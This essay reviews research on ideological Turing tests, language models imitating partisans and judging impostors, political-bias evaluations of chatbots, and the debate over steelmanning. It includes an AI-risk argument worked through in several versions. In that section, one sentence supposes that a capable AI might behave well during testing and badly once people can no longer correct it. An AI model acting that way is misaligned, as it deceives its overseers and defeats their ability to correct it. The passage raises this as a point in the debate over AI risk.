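Brand and colleagues collected arguments from 600 people, 100 on each side of three disputes. Each person gave three reasons for their own side and three for the other, producing about 1,200 arguments per dispute. Another 1,200 people, also divided equally among the six positions, rated the arguments. Each row of the table below compares arguments for a position written by its supporters with those written by its opponents. The ratings are out of 7 and come from people who hold that position.

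| Position argued | Impostors | Mean rating, real holders' arguments | Mean rating, impostors' arguments | Impostors' arguments passing, absolute criterion | Impostors' arguments passing, relative criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | Non-vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Against veganism | Vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| For Covid vaccines | Opponents of the vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
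| Against Covid vaccines | Supporters of the vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| For Brexit | Remainers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |
| Against Brexit | Leavers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |

The result for vegans depends on the criterion, because even non-vegans are lukewarm about their own side's arguments. The choice of criterion matters less for vaccines, where people who actually held each position rated their own side's arguments at nearly 6 on average. The relative threshold is therefore also 6, or "agree," and the two criteria should give identical results. For arguments against the vaccines, however, they give 49% and 54%, which suggests an error in one of the published figures.

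The pass rates obscure a pattern in the mean ratings. Impostors' arguments scored lower than real ones in every row, but the gap varied by topic. It was at most 0.2 points for veganism, about a quarter of a point for Brexit, and between half and three quarters of a point for vaccines. Neither side in the vaccine dispute imitated the other as well as Leavers and Remainers did. Some supporters of the vaccines offered caricatures, such as the claim about becoming magnetic, which may have lowered their average, but opponents fell short by even more.

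Brand and colleagues report high levels of mutual understanding, but concede that the pass rates could count as either a surprising success or a surprising failure at stating opponents' views. Knowing what share of arguments by people who really hold those views reaches the same threshold would help settle this.

The researchers had thought minorities might do better, since vegans and vaccine refusers hear the majority's reasons far more often than the majority hears theirs. After accounting for differences between individual writers, raters and arguments, they found no evidence that either side of any dispute was better at passing, except that non-vegans did better than vegans under the absolute criterion.

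### Who passes

Before writing anything, participants in the Brexit and veganism studies said whether they thought people on the other side had good reasons, and whether they thought them ignorant, irrational or immoral. (The vaccine arguments came from an earlier project whose participants were not asked these questions.) Those who later passed had milder views of their opponents. On Brexit the difference was small, with 38% of those who failed and 41% of those who passed rejecting the idea that their opponents were ignorant. On veganism, 44% of those who failed and 70% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral.

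The veganism figures use the absolute criterion. Under the relative criterion they become 56% and 58%, and the difference almost disappears. This is likely because vegans failed the absolute criterion much more often than non-vegans. Many vegans think eating animals is wrong, so they are more likely than non-vegans to call their opponents immoral. Comparing people who passed with people who failed would then largely mean comparing non-vegans with vegans, and the researchers' model, as they describe it, includes no term for which side a participant was on. The remaining link between understanding opponents and thinking well of them is two or three percentage points, which is enough to detect in a large sample but too weak to predict much about any one person.

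The link probably doesn't come from hostile people spoiling their entries with insults, because the researchers removed the insults before anyone rated the arguments. Taking the test can't have caused the milder views either, because participants had reported them beforehand. People who are charitable toward their opponents may take more care in stating their opponents' reasons, or people who already understand those reasons may think better of the opponents who hold them.

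Brand and colleagues also predicted that people who knew more about a dispute, or argued about it more, would be better at passing. They asked participants how often they researched the topic, for example by reading or listening to podcasts, and how often they discussed it with people who disagreed. They then compared those who did so at least most months with everyone else. Neither activity helped on any of the three topics, and people who discussed vaccines with opponents did worse. The 89% credible interval for that effect, the range in which the true value lies with 89% probability according to their model, ran from −0.62 to −0.03. The researchers treat an effect as strong if this interval excludes zero, so by their own rule the vaccine result is evidence of the opposite of what they predicted, although they report it only as a failure to support their prediction.

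On veganism, too, people who researched and discussed the topic more were less likely to pass, though only under the absolute criterion. The researchers suggest that people who study an issue closely may lose the ability to relate to the other side. They also acknowledge that the result may simply reflect that vegans, who did badly under this criterion, talk about veganism more than non-vegans do. Self-reports of how often people discuss a topic are also unreliable, and they don't measure how well the discussions went, including whether people listened to their opponents.

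Mastroianni similarly found that living among supporters of the other party made little difference. Exposure to the other side alone did not reliably improve people's imitations of it in either study, which suggests that long experience of a dispute does not guarantee an accurate picture of the opposition.

Brand and colleagues doubt that open-mindedness is a general trait that people carry from one topic to another. They think how well people understand their opponents depends on who those opponents are and on what experience people have had of them. Pass rates in their studies do vary by topic, but each study had different participants, so the data cannot show whether someone who passes on Brexit would also pass on vaccines. Testing the same people on several disputes would show whether a pass on one is any evidence of fairness on another.

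### A poor result on health reform

Not every experiment has found that people imitate their opponents well. In *The Straw Man Effect*, Mike Yeomans asked people to argue for and against ObamaCare, the American health reform of 2010. According to Experimental History, they were bad at pretending to be on the other side.

Mastroianni suggests two reasons for the difference from his own result. One is that party membership covers so many subjects that an impostor can choose the ones he knows best, whereas someone arguing about one law has to know why people support or oppose that law. But Brexit and vaccines are also single issues, and the British participants did tolerably well on them. Perhaps years of argument had made the standard reasons for and against leaving the European Union familiar to everyone, while few Americans could explain what the health reform did.

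The other suggestion is that the participants only had to list arguments, not write a whole statement. A list gives an impostor less room for the personal details and party slogans that make a statement sound sincere, so judges have little to go on but the arguments. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because Brand and colleagues also asked for lists and found their participants' performance encouraging.

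A third possibility is that the studies differ less in how people performed than in how the researchers defined success. The British impostors' arguments scored below the real ones in all six comparisons, and fewer than half of the Brexit arguments passed by the absolute criterion. Someone trying to show that people attack straw men could present those figures as a failure. Mastroianni's readers could not spot impostors, but his colleague's model could, so his study would also have looked different had he scored the text instead of the readers' guesses. Researchers would have to use the same design on both subjects to find out whether Americans understand each other's parties better than each other's views on health reform.

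### Whether taking the test reduces hostility

Brand and colleagues measured opinions of opponents only before the task, so they could not tell whether the task changed those opinions. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, measured them before and after. They analyzed data from 203 participants recruited from courses and a volunteer pool at a large American university. The participants had opinions on issues such as abortion law, affirmative action and mask rules and were willing to discuss them.

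A computer randomly chose about half the participants to defend the position they rejected. It then paired each of them with someone who had the same real opinion and would defend it sincerely. In a debate about abortion, for instance, both students might support abortion rights, but one would pose as an opponent. They had 25 minutes to prepare and another 25 to argue in an anonymous chat. Three other participants then read the chat and decided who was pretending and who had the better argument. To earn the main bonus, a student had to be judged both sincere and the better arguer.

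The 151 debaters took part in the fall of 2023. A year later, the researchers had 52 other students write a statement for their own side or the other side, with the same amount of time and the same kind of judging but no debate.

Everyone rated how warmly they felt toward people who agreed with the policy in question and toward people who disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used the lower of the two ratings, which averaged about 35 before the task. They asked again right after the task and once more two to six weeks later. The next table gives the changes in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. Positive numbers mean warmer feelings. One standard deviation was about 20 points before the task, so a change of 0.45 is roughly nine points.

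| Change in warmth | Right after | Two to six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing for the other side | 0.45 (0.10 to 0.81) | −0.15 (−0.60 to 0.30) |
| Debating for the other side | 0.26 (0.06 to 0.47) | 0.37 (0.12 to 0.61) |
| Writing for the other side, compared with writing for one's own | 0.55 (0.05 to 1.06) | −0.15 (−0.84 to 0.53) |
| Debating for the other side, compared with debating for one's own | 0.11 (−0.18 to 0.39) | 0.21 (−0.13 to 0.56) |

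Students who wrote as an opponent immediately felt warmer toward their opponents, but weeks later the researchers could no longer detect the effect. Students who debated as an opponent warmed less at first, but when the researchers asked again, they still felt warmer than at the start. Gamba and colleagues conclude that arguing the other side's case in a live exchange makes the improvement last.

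Their data don't establish this. Only 118 of the 203 students answered the last survey, including 13 of the 25 who had written for the other side. With so few people, the interval for that group includes both a substantial cooling and a moderate warming. A lasting effect in one group and no detectable effect in another does not show that the groups differ, and when the researchers compared them directly, the gap of about half a standard deviation was not statistically significant. In an alternative analysis of each person's change in score, the debaters' improvement was only marginal. The writers also did the task a year after the debaters, so anything that changed on campus in between could have affected the comparison.

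The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to the ideological Turing test. Students who debated as impostors ended up warmer than they began, but not detectably warmer than students who debated for their own side. The conversation itself may therefore have caused some of the warming. Students who debated for their own side still heard the case against it, while those who defended their own view alone in writing heard nothing new and did not warm at all. The study had no group that only answered the surveys, so it did not measure how much feelings drift on their own.

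The two students in each debate held the same real view. One argued for it, and the other argued against it while hiding that they agreed. So any warming the debates produced must have come from the arguments, or from the effort of making them, rather than from discovering that a person on the other side was likable.

Opinions on the issues moved more than feelings did. Students who wrote for the other side shifted toward it by 0.91 standard deviations, and those who debated for it by 0.61. Weeks later the shifts were still 0.73 and 0.50. Some drift toward the middle would be expected anyway, because the researchers had excluded anyone with a neutral opinion, and people with strong opinions on one survey tend to give slightly milder answers on the next. But students who argued for the other side moved further than those who argued for their own, by 0.78 in writing and 0.42 in debate. Only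 the difference in writing was still detectable at the end. Testing whether people understand a view can evidently also make them more sympathetic to it, at least for a while.

Students who convinced the judges changed their opinions no more than those who didn't, and if anything, those who won on both sincerity and argument changed theirs slightly less at first. The researchers infer that what matters is preparing the case, not performing it well. Together with the British results, this suggests that people who can pass may already think slightly better of their opponents, but that passing does not in itself improve their opinion. Organizers who want to reduce hostility therefore have little reason to announce winners.

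The participants were students, 60% of them liberal and only 10% conservative, who had said in advance that they were willing to discuss the issue. That condition would have excluded people who refuse to talk to the other side, whose hostility matters most. Even among these willing participants, the researchers estimate that only about a quarter of those who debated as impostors would do it again without pay, and the figure was no higher than 36% in any group. The researchers think that anonymity and the lack of an audience kept the debates from hardening people's positions, which earlier adversarial exercises have sometimes done. A public test with the results posted online would have neither protection.

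Earlier experiments on taking an opponent's perspective have had mixed results. Gamba and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Tuller and colleagues as one of several in which a writing exercise reduced polarization. Stanley and colleagues found in 2020 that showing people the reasons for an opposing view improved their impression of those who held it, which suggests that some of the benefit doesn't require impersonating anyone.

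By contrast, in three experiments published in 2019, with 2,734 participants in total, Catapano and colleagues asked people to come up with arguments for a view they rejected. As the researchers had thought might happen, participants who first imagined being someone who held the view became less receptive to it, and changed their minds less, than those who produced arguments without imagining anyone. The Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open* reports the researchers' conclusion that arguing against yourself can shift an entrenched opinion, but that taking an opponent's perspective can undermine the effect.

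Their explanation is that people who imagine being an opponent produce arguments that would convince that opponent, and these often rest on values they don't share themselves. A secular supporter of abortion rights who imagines being a devout opponent will write about the sanctity of life as God's gift, which gives him no reason to reconsider. If he instead looks for the arguments against abortion that he himself finds strongest, he may find one that troubles him.

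These findings are compatible with those of Gamba and colleagues because the two teams made different comparisons. In the debate study, people who argued for the other side moved further than people who argued for their own. In Catapano's experiments, which tested whether imagining an opponent helped, everybody argued for the other side. Arguing for the other side can therefore soften people, but less so when they do it in the voice of an opponent.

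That would count against the ideological Turing test as a way of changing minds, since the test rewards people for sounding like a real opponent, not for finding an argument that persuades them. None of these experiments compared the two instructions under test conditions, with judges and a bonus. An experimenter could tell one group to write what would convince opponents that they were one of them, tell another to write the strongest case they themselves could find for the same position, and measure both groups' feelings and opinions a month later.

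## Language models as impostors, judges and go-betweens

Someone asked to write 100 words as a member of the other party can now get them from a chatbot in seconds. A pass used to be evidence of understanding because people who don't understand a view tend to imitate it badly. Suppose 80% of people who understand a view would pass a test, but only 30% of those who don't. A pass then multiplies the odds that the test-taker understands the view by 80/30, or about 2.7. If everyone submits entries from a model that passes 80% of the time, the result doesn't change those odds.

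Someone who spends a week asking a chatbot why people hold a view, then answers questions without it, has learned the view much as he might have from a book. Organizers therefore only need to control the test itself, but asking questions live isn't enough if people type their answers, because a chatbot could be writing them. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments with nearly 500 participants, in which an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then decided which was the person. After five minutes, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it what sort of character to play, and 36% of the time when they didn't.

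A contestant in Caplan's chat room could therefore paste the voters' questions into a chatbot and copy back its answers. Supervising contestants in a room without computers, or questioning them aloud, would prevent this. Knowledgeable judges may also help a little, since undergraduates at the university did slightly better than interrogators from the internet, possibly because the undergraduates could ask about life on campus.

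### How well models imitate a point of view

Sounding human is easier than sounding like someone who holds a particular view. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) tested imitations of panelists on the BBC debate program *Question Time*. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, a question from the program and the first paragraph of a panelist's Wikipedia article, and told it to answer as that person. They showed 948 British adults real and imitated answers to the same questions without telling them that any were fake. The participants rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers, by a wide margin when they saw one answer at a time and a small one when they saw both together. They gave lower ratings to real answers that the researchers had attributed to the wrong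 person, so they weren't believing everything.

The imitations were often inaccurate. Raters thought about half of them differed in content from the real answer. The researchers examined 50 of these and found that 13 took a different position from the panelist's, which suggests that about 13% of all the imitations did. In another 14, the model answered a question that the panelist had dodged, which probably made it look better. The raters were a cross-section of the public, not the panelists or their allies. An ideological Turing test with judges like these could pass an impostor who got the view wrong.

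Models also exaggerate the views of the partisans they imitate. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, told GPT-4o to answer as a typical Democrat or a typical Republican, and compared its positions on six questions about green consumption with the answers of 500 real partisans. The Democratic chatbot was 0.56 standard deviations more extreme than real Democrats, and the Republican chatbot was 0.61 more extreme than real Republicans. On a five-point scale, the real parties' averages were 0.42 points apart and the chatbots' were about 1.5 apart.

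Even so, Democrats' guesses about Republicans were off by more than twice as much as the Republican chatbot was. The Democratic chatbot, however, was less accurate about Democrats than Republicans' guesses were. Whether a caricature informs or misleads people depends on how inaccurate their own picture already was.

Giving a model more information about a person doesn't necessarily make its imitation more realistic. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) used six models to run more than 1,000 agents imitating individual users in online political debate. Agents given more of a user's past behavior were more coherent but less realistic, with too many partisan hashtags and emojis and more hostility. They caricatured right-leaning users the most.

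Language models imitate some parties better than others. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), researchers built stand-ins for Swiss lawmakers from data up to 2023 and compared the stand-ins' ratings on later popular votes with ratings based on the same lawmakers' speeches. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. One explanation is that politicians on the right more often describe how things are, while those on the left more often say what should be done, and statements about what should be done are easier to score as support or opposition. Uneven training data might also explain the gap.

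*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports that models could predict most individual votes, but had trouble predicting those of politicians whose views were far from the models' own leanings. Models might likewise imitate one camp in the AI debate better than the other, so an organizer who allowed them would give that camp's opponents an advantage.

Models also produce less variety than people do. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, had a model impersonate each of more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science and answer a questionnaire on whether science describes the world as it really is. The average answers were within a few percent of the real ones, but the impersonations were much more consistent in their philosophy than the people. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political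 structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) similarly finds that publics generated by models can show recognizable political patterns without the diversity of real populations. This uniformity could help a model pass, because judges in Libresco's contests often doubted real Christians whose beliefs were unusual, and a model that gives the textbook version of a view won't raise that doubt.

Close questioning might expose a model, though the evidence is indirect. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, gave four small models eight personas, from far left to far right, and had them reply to posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When a persona answered a counterargument, its replies stuck more closely to the assigned ideology and were more often extreme. A real believer might concede a point, so a questioner could look for someone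 who never does. But all 11,520 replies were scored by a version of one of the four models that wrote them, and no human judged any.

Judges who know their subject well should be harder to fool. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) report in *Who are you?* that in earlier research, imitations of one individual did far better with strangers than with acquaintances. In their own live game, friends and colleagues of one of the researchers chatted with two players and guessed which was him. The judges chose a model that drew on ten years of his messages over friends impersonating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and they chose him over the model in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. In an ideological Turing test, the equivalent of acquaintances is people who have spent years arguing for a view, and casual supporters could vote very differently.

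### Models as judges

Models used as judges could supply as many votes as an organizer needs, but researchers have mostly tested them on tasks that only resemble the judge's, such as recognizing which side a text is on. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), the proprietary models' partisanship scores for 250 news segments accounted for 82% to 84% of the variation in human coders' scores. This skill doesn't help a judge detect an impostor, because a convincing Republican statement reads as Republican even if a Democrat wrote it.

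Software is often better than people at recognizing machine-written text. Herbold and colleagues report that a detection model was 89% accurate on their material. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* reports that, for Japanese texts, only 31.5% of readers' judgments correctly identified human writing as human. But a detector may flag a skeptic's sincere essay because a chatbot tidied it, and will not flag a fake skeptic's essay that a concerned researcher wrote by hand.

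A detector could still screen entries, but it would wrongly flag some honest contestants. Suppose 20 of 100 entries are machine-written and the detector classifies 89% of each kind correctly. It would flag about 18 of the 20 machine-written entries and about 9 of the 80 written by people, so about a third of the flagged entries would be human-written.

The judge in an ideological Turing test has to decide whether the writer believes what he wrote. In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) took on a similar task, training small language models to separate truthful from deceptive statements, including statements of personal opinion. They used trained models because people's intuitive judgments of deception are no better than chance. A trained statistical method also beat the human readers in the 2019 partisan study, whereas GPT-4 did poorly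 as a judge, according to Experimental History. Nobody seems to have published a test of the latest models on this task. Training a judge on a new dispute would require statements by known impostors, which means running the human test first.

A judge that only reads a transcript is also at a disadvantage. In *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues gave transcripts of Turing tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human readers, and asked them to decide whether a participant was a person or a machine. The models and the readers were less accurate than interrogators who had asked their own questions, and overall they did worse than chance. A model would probably be more useful as a judge if it could ask questions too.

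To score by agreement, a model must predict whether a particular person would accept a statement. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers asked 4,500 Americans for their opinions on public questions, such as technology policy, and then had them rate how well a model's summary of other people's opinions captured their own. General-purpose models rated the same summaries after seeing the same opinions, and their ratings never correlated with people's above 0.4. A much smaller model reached about 0.48 after training on 3,600 of the human judgments. Each judgment came from a single person, so some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human ratings, but models are still poor substitutes for asking people whether a summary represents them.

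### Models as go-betweens

A model can also summarize each side's view and let people who hold that view correct the summary. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used a simple version of this in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. GPT-4.1 summarized what each of 1,983 American partisans had written about an issue, and each could edit their summary before rating how much they agreed with it.

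Each participant then talked to a chatbot that claimed to belong to one of the parties. Participants thought a chatbot represented its claimed party less accurately when it defied expectations, for example when a supposed Republican agreed with a Democrat. Asking people whether an account of their opponents sounds right may therefore reward stereotypes, which is another reason to let the opponents judge it.

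The Habermas Machine, a 2024 system described in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, uses a model to draft group statements from participants' opinions, then revises the drafts after participants rank and criticize them. Participants preferred the model's statements to human-written ones in 56% of cases. The model's statements and the human-written ones didn't differ significantly in how well they included the minority's position.

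The study of 4,500 Americans found that minorities did worse. It also compared 18 models and found that their summaries tended to underrepresent minority views. A summary of the AI skeptics' position could easily have the same fault. If most skeptics think superintelligence is far off, a summary with only that view might satisfy them but leave out the skeptics who expect it soon and think it will be easy to control.

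In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to help two camps of scientists who disagreed about how people estimate the share of minority faces in a display. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design or carry out a study together under agreed rules. The models extracted and organized each camp's claims, which helped locate the central disagreements, and drafted experiments to test them. The scientists refined the drafts into two experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities.

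Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, and by more when the faces belonged to a group that was also a minority where the participants lived. After the camps saw the data, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The models may have sped up the process or made it seem fairer, but Mellers and colleagues had no comparison group working without them, and the data alone may explain the convergence. Their method also required a question that an experiment could settle within months.

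A go-between may be most useful when the two sides would rather not talk. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked partisans to choose between discussing immigration with an opponent for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for some time. On average, they would reflect on death for up to 9.65 minutes to avoid a human opponent, but only 5.06 to avoid a chatbot playing one. After a short chat with such a chatbot, 67% chose to talk to a real opponent rather than reflect on death, compared with 61% of people who had chatted about cats and dogs. In a separate experiment, the conversations made people feel warmer toward the other party, but most of the effect was gone within a week.

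However, if preparing an opponent's case is what changes people's opinions, as Gamba and colleagues inferred, people who let a model draft the case and only check what it has written about their own side will miss that benefit.

### What developers test

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states that Claude should be able to pass an ideological Turing test by describing each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support." The evaluation in the same post instead measures whether a model's answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence when prompts approach a political topic from opposite sides. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the two answers to each pair. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on this measure, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's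 Llama 4 66%.

These scores measure whether a model treats the two sides equally. A model that wrote equally detailed straw men of both parties could score well, and no Democrats or Republicans judged whether the answers represented them. When Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, the two agreed on 92% of pairs, but that only shows that models apply the instructions consistently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one answer was neutral and apparently helpful but hadn't done what the prompt asked.

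The evaluation also measures how often answers acknowledge opposing arguments, which Opus 4.1 did 46% of the time. That may be desirable in a chatbot, but in an ideological Turing test a Republican essay full of concessions to Democrats might make judges suspicious. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so outside researchers could have partisans rate the answers alongside arguments by real members of their own party, as Brand and colleagues did with human impostors.

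## How steelmanning works and how it differs from passing as an opponent

Steelmanning, unlike an ideological Turing test, has no judges. A critic can do it alone, and nobody else need ever see the result.

### Repairing an argument before answering it

The critic first states the opponent's claim and the premises behind it, then replaces the weakest premise with the best one available and answers the resulting argument.

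The economist David Henderson argues against steelmanning in Econlib's *Strawmen, Steelmen and Bad Faith* (2021), but one of his examples illustrates the steps. Someone claims that a higher minimum wage helps the lowest-paid workers and has no downside for them. The weak premise is that there is no downside, since employers may dismiss the least skilled or cut benefits other than pay. A critic could replace that premise with the monopsony argument. Where workers have few employers to choose from, an employer can hold pay below what the work is worth to him, so the law can raise wages without making it unprofitable to keep anyone on. Since it is no longer enough to point out that firms sometimes lay people off, the critic now has to argue about how many low-paid workers face such employers and how large a raise those employers could absorb.

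Addison (2023), in *In favor of steelmanning*, says the critic decides which version is the "best available", because he is trying to improve his own beliefs. If the opponent dislikes the improved version, the critic may have more to learn from him but hasn't done the exercise wrongly. In an ideological Turing test, the same reaction would count as a failure.

Some people use "steelmanning" to mean something milder. A commenter on Henderson's post distinguishes "conversational" steelmanning, which means reading each step of an argument as generously as the speaker's words allow, from "subject" steelmanning, which means looking for the best case for a position no matter who has made it. Much of the quarrel over steelmanning comes from people doing subject steelmanning when their opponent expected the conversational kind.

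A critic who judges his own steelman can easily build a weak one and take credit for refuting it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Steelmanning" and Interpretive Charity*, a law professor says he sometimes has students argue both sides of a dispute in an exam and bases the grade on the worse argument. This safeguard gives students a reason to work hardest on the side they find less natural, but it requires an examiner.

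The term "steelmanning" is recent. In *Against Steelmanning* (Skeptic Ink, 2018), Edward Clint argues that people should drop the practice and traces the term to an October 31, 2012 essay on statistics by Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford.

### Mill, charity and Rapoport's rules

John Stuart Mill remarked in *On Liberty* (1859) that everyone knows he is fallible, yet few people suppose that an opinion they feel certain of might be one of their mistakes. His remedy was to learn the other side's case. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, he holds that someone who can't refute the opposing reasons, or doesn't know them, has no ground for preferring his own opinion. He has to hear those reasons from people who believe them, not just from his own teachers, and know them in their "most plausible and persuasive form." According to FIRE, an American free-speech organization,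 Mill also thought that where an important truth has no opponents, people must imagine some.

The principle of charity is narrower than steelmanning. A charitable reader who finds a statement ambiguous chooses the reading that makes the speaker more reasonable. Clint points out that the principle applies only to ambiguous statements, whereas a steelmanner edits an argument even when its meaning is clear. A commenter on *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity* proposes testing whether a reading is charitable by asking whether the speaker would agree that this is what he meant. If the speaker is absent or dead, the reader can still guess the answer.

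Charity can also make an argument easier to dismiss. The law professor describes a reader who finds a judge's reasoning strange, charitably assumes that it rests on the judge's political philosophy, and then rejects the philosophy. Someone worried about AI could likewise try to be generous to a skeptic by assuming that faith in free markets explains a puzzling argument, and end up accusing the skeptic of bias.

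Dennett's advice to restate an opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction is the first of four rules he took from Anatol Rapoport, a social psychologist and game theorist. According to *Rapoport's Rules*, the critic next names the points on which they agree, especially any that most people would dispute, then mentions anything he has learned from the opponent, and only then criticizes. None of the four rules requires him to improve the opponent's argument. Dennett offered them as an antidote to caricature because, as Farnam Street quotes him, a critic who is sure his opponent must be confused somewhere tends to interpret the opponent uncharitably.

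### One skeptical argument in three versions

Some skeptics about AI risk point out that no technology has ever caused human extinction. A hostile critic might report this as "Humanity has never died out, so it never will." That is easy to refute, since the same could have been said of every extinct species before it died out. But it is a straw man, because the critic has turned a claim about what is likely into a claim about what is possible.

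A skeptic who relies on the argument would more likely say, "People have warned that one invention after another would finish us, and none has. AI is another invention, so I would need very strong evidence to believe that this one will." An impostor in an ideological Turing test should write something like this.

The weakest premise is that AI belongs with the other inventions, so that their record shows how dangerous it is. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession helps to show how much depends on it. If all we know about a danger is that it has struck s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it strikes next time at

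(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With a thousand inventions and no extinctions, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/1,002, or about 0.1%, that the next invention will wipe out humanity. But some of those inventions, such as the bicycle, could never have done so. If only nuclear weapons and engineered viruses could have, the chance is 1/4. Neither figure is a sensible estimate for AI, because the rule treats all the trials as alike and ignores everything else we know. Still, the skeptic's conclusion depends heavily on which inventions he counts. Also, if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so anyone who looks back will find no extinctions, however great the danger was.

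A critic can steelman the argument by replacing the record of extinctions with a record of smaller disasters. After exploding boilers killed people, engineers and governments introduced better designs and inspections. When scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase them out. The improved argument is that dangerous technologies usually do limited harm before they can do unlimited harm, and that people respond to the limited harm. AI could cause extinction only if it became able to kill everyone without first causing failures serious enough to make people stop or fix it. That is unlikely because it would depart from long experience.

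This version avoids both weaknesses. It doesn't depend on how many inventions have been harmless. Survivors could have recorded a technological disaster that killed half of humanity, and they have recorded none.

A concerned person could still reply that faulty boilers didn't hide their faults, but a capable AI might behave well during testing and badly once people could no longer correct it. Companies might also ignore a warning for fear that competitors would overtake them. The dispute now depends on whether clear warnings of dangerous AI would come in time and whether people would act on them. These are possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main dispute, and both sides could look for evidence on them.

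Some skeptics who appeal to history might reject the steelman. One who thinks AI is only a tool doesn't expect to need the warnings, and one who opposes regulation won't welcome a case that relies on governments restricting dangerous technologies. If an impostor submitted the steelman to judges like these, they might well take him for a worried person trying to calm himself down, and they would be nearly right. The plainer version would probably fool them, but an impostor could write it without noticing its weakest premise.

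A critic who answered only the plainer version would leave the argument from smaller disasters unanswered, but answering only the steelman would ignore what the skeptic had said, and he might reasonably feel unheard.

### Which exercise should be the norm

In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), Rob Bensinger argues that people should organize most disagreements around learning about the subject, passing each other's ideological Turing tests (ITTs), or finding cruxes. He cares whether someone can correctly describe the other person's beliefs and reasoning, not whether they can imitate the jargon. He says steelmanning is useful for coming up with unconventional ideas, but people shouldn't use it in most arguments.

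His main reason is that what a person believes is a question of fact, but a steelmanner treats it like a game in which fairness requires giving everyone's view some points for credibility. Replacing a mistaken belief with a better one makes the mistake harder to notice and the person's behavior harder to understand. The extinction example supports him. A critic who credited the skeptic with the argument from smaller disasters would expect a serious AI accident to alarm the skeptic. If the skeptic instead believes that inventions never wipe us out, the accident may not alarm him.

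Bensinger objects even more to "charity." People use the word for finding out what someone means, improving what they said, and being friendly, and can slide from one meaning to another without noticing. They can also avoid defending a view by calling an accurate but unflattering description of it uncharitable. Bensinger wants to replace the word, though he conceded in 2019 that its ambiguity lets people abandon a bad claim with little embarrassment by saying they had meant a better one all along.

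He quotes two people who have been steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in 2017 that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views." Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for his warnings about AI, thinks steelmanning doesn't belong in a conversation with someone you respect, but suits someone who has met an idea only in a garbled popular version and wonders what an intelligent believer would say.

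These complaints come from two prominent people with unusual views, whom strangers often misdescribe. They are good evidence of how it feels to be steelmanned. Bensinger's case is persuasive when the purpose of a conversation is to understand a particular person. It is much weaker for someone trying to decide how dangerous AI is, because that person needs the best arguments on each side, including any that nobody has made yet.

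In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024), Zack M. Davis starts from that second purpose, arguing that a truth-seeker usually wants to know about the world and is less interested in other people's beliefs about it. He couldn't pass as a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception, and he accepts this because he already has strong reasons to doubt both and not enough time to master the case for them. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass as him before they criticize his ideas, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his errors.

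Davis thinks steelmanning, by contrast, comes naturally to someone who wants to learn. He learns nothing from refuting a critic's flawed objection, but if he repairs it first, the repaired version may expose a real weakness in his ideas. He compares this to programming, where the author of some code adopts a colleague's suggested change after modifying it. He says nobody considers this rude, and programmers don't even have a name for it.

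The comparison holds only if the other person can see the change and reject it. Programmers also usually agree on what the program is supposed to do, and they can run it to check whether the change works. People arguing about AI catastrophe have no such test and may disagree about what would count as an improvement.

Davis admits that people who think they are steelmanning sometimes produce a worse argument than the original, and calls the ideological Turing test a crucial remedy when that happens. But these people don't know they need it. If they judge their steelmen as badly as the writers in the 2019 partisan study judged their own imitations, someone else will have to notice the problem, and the opponent is best placed to notice it.

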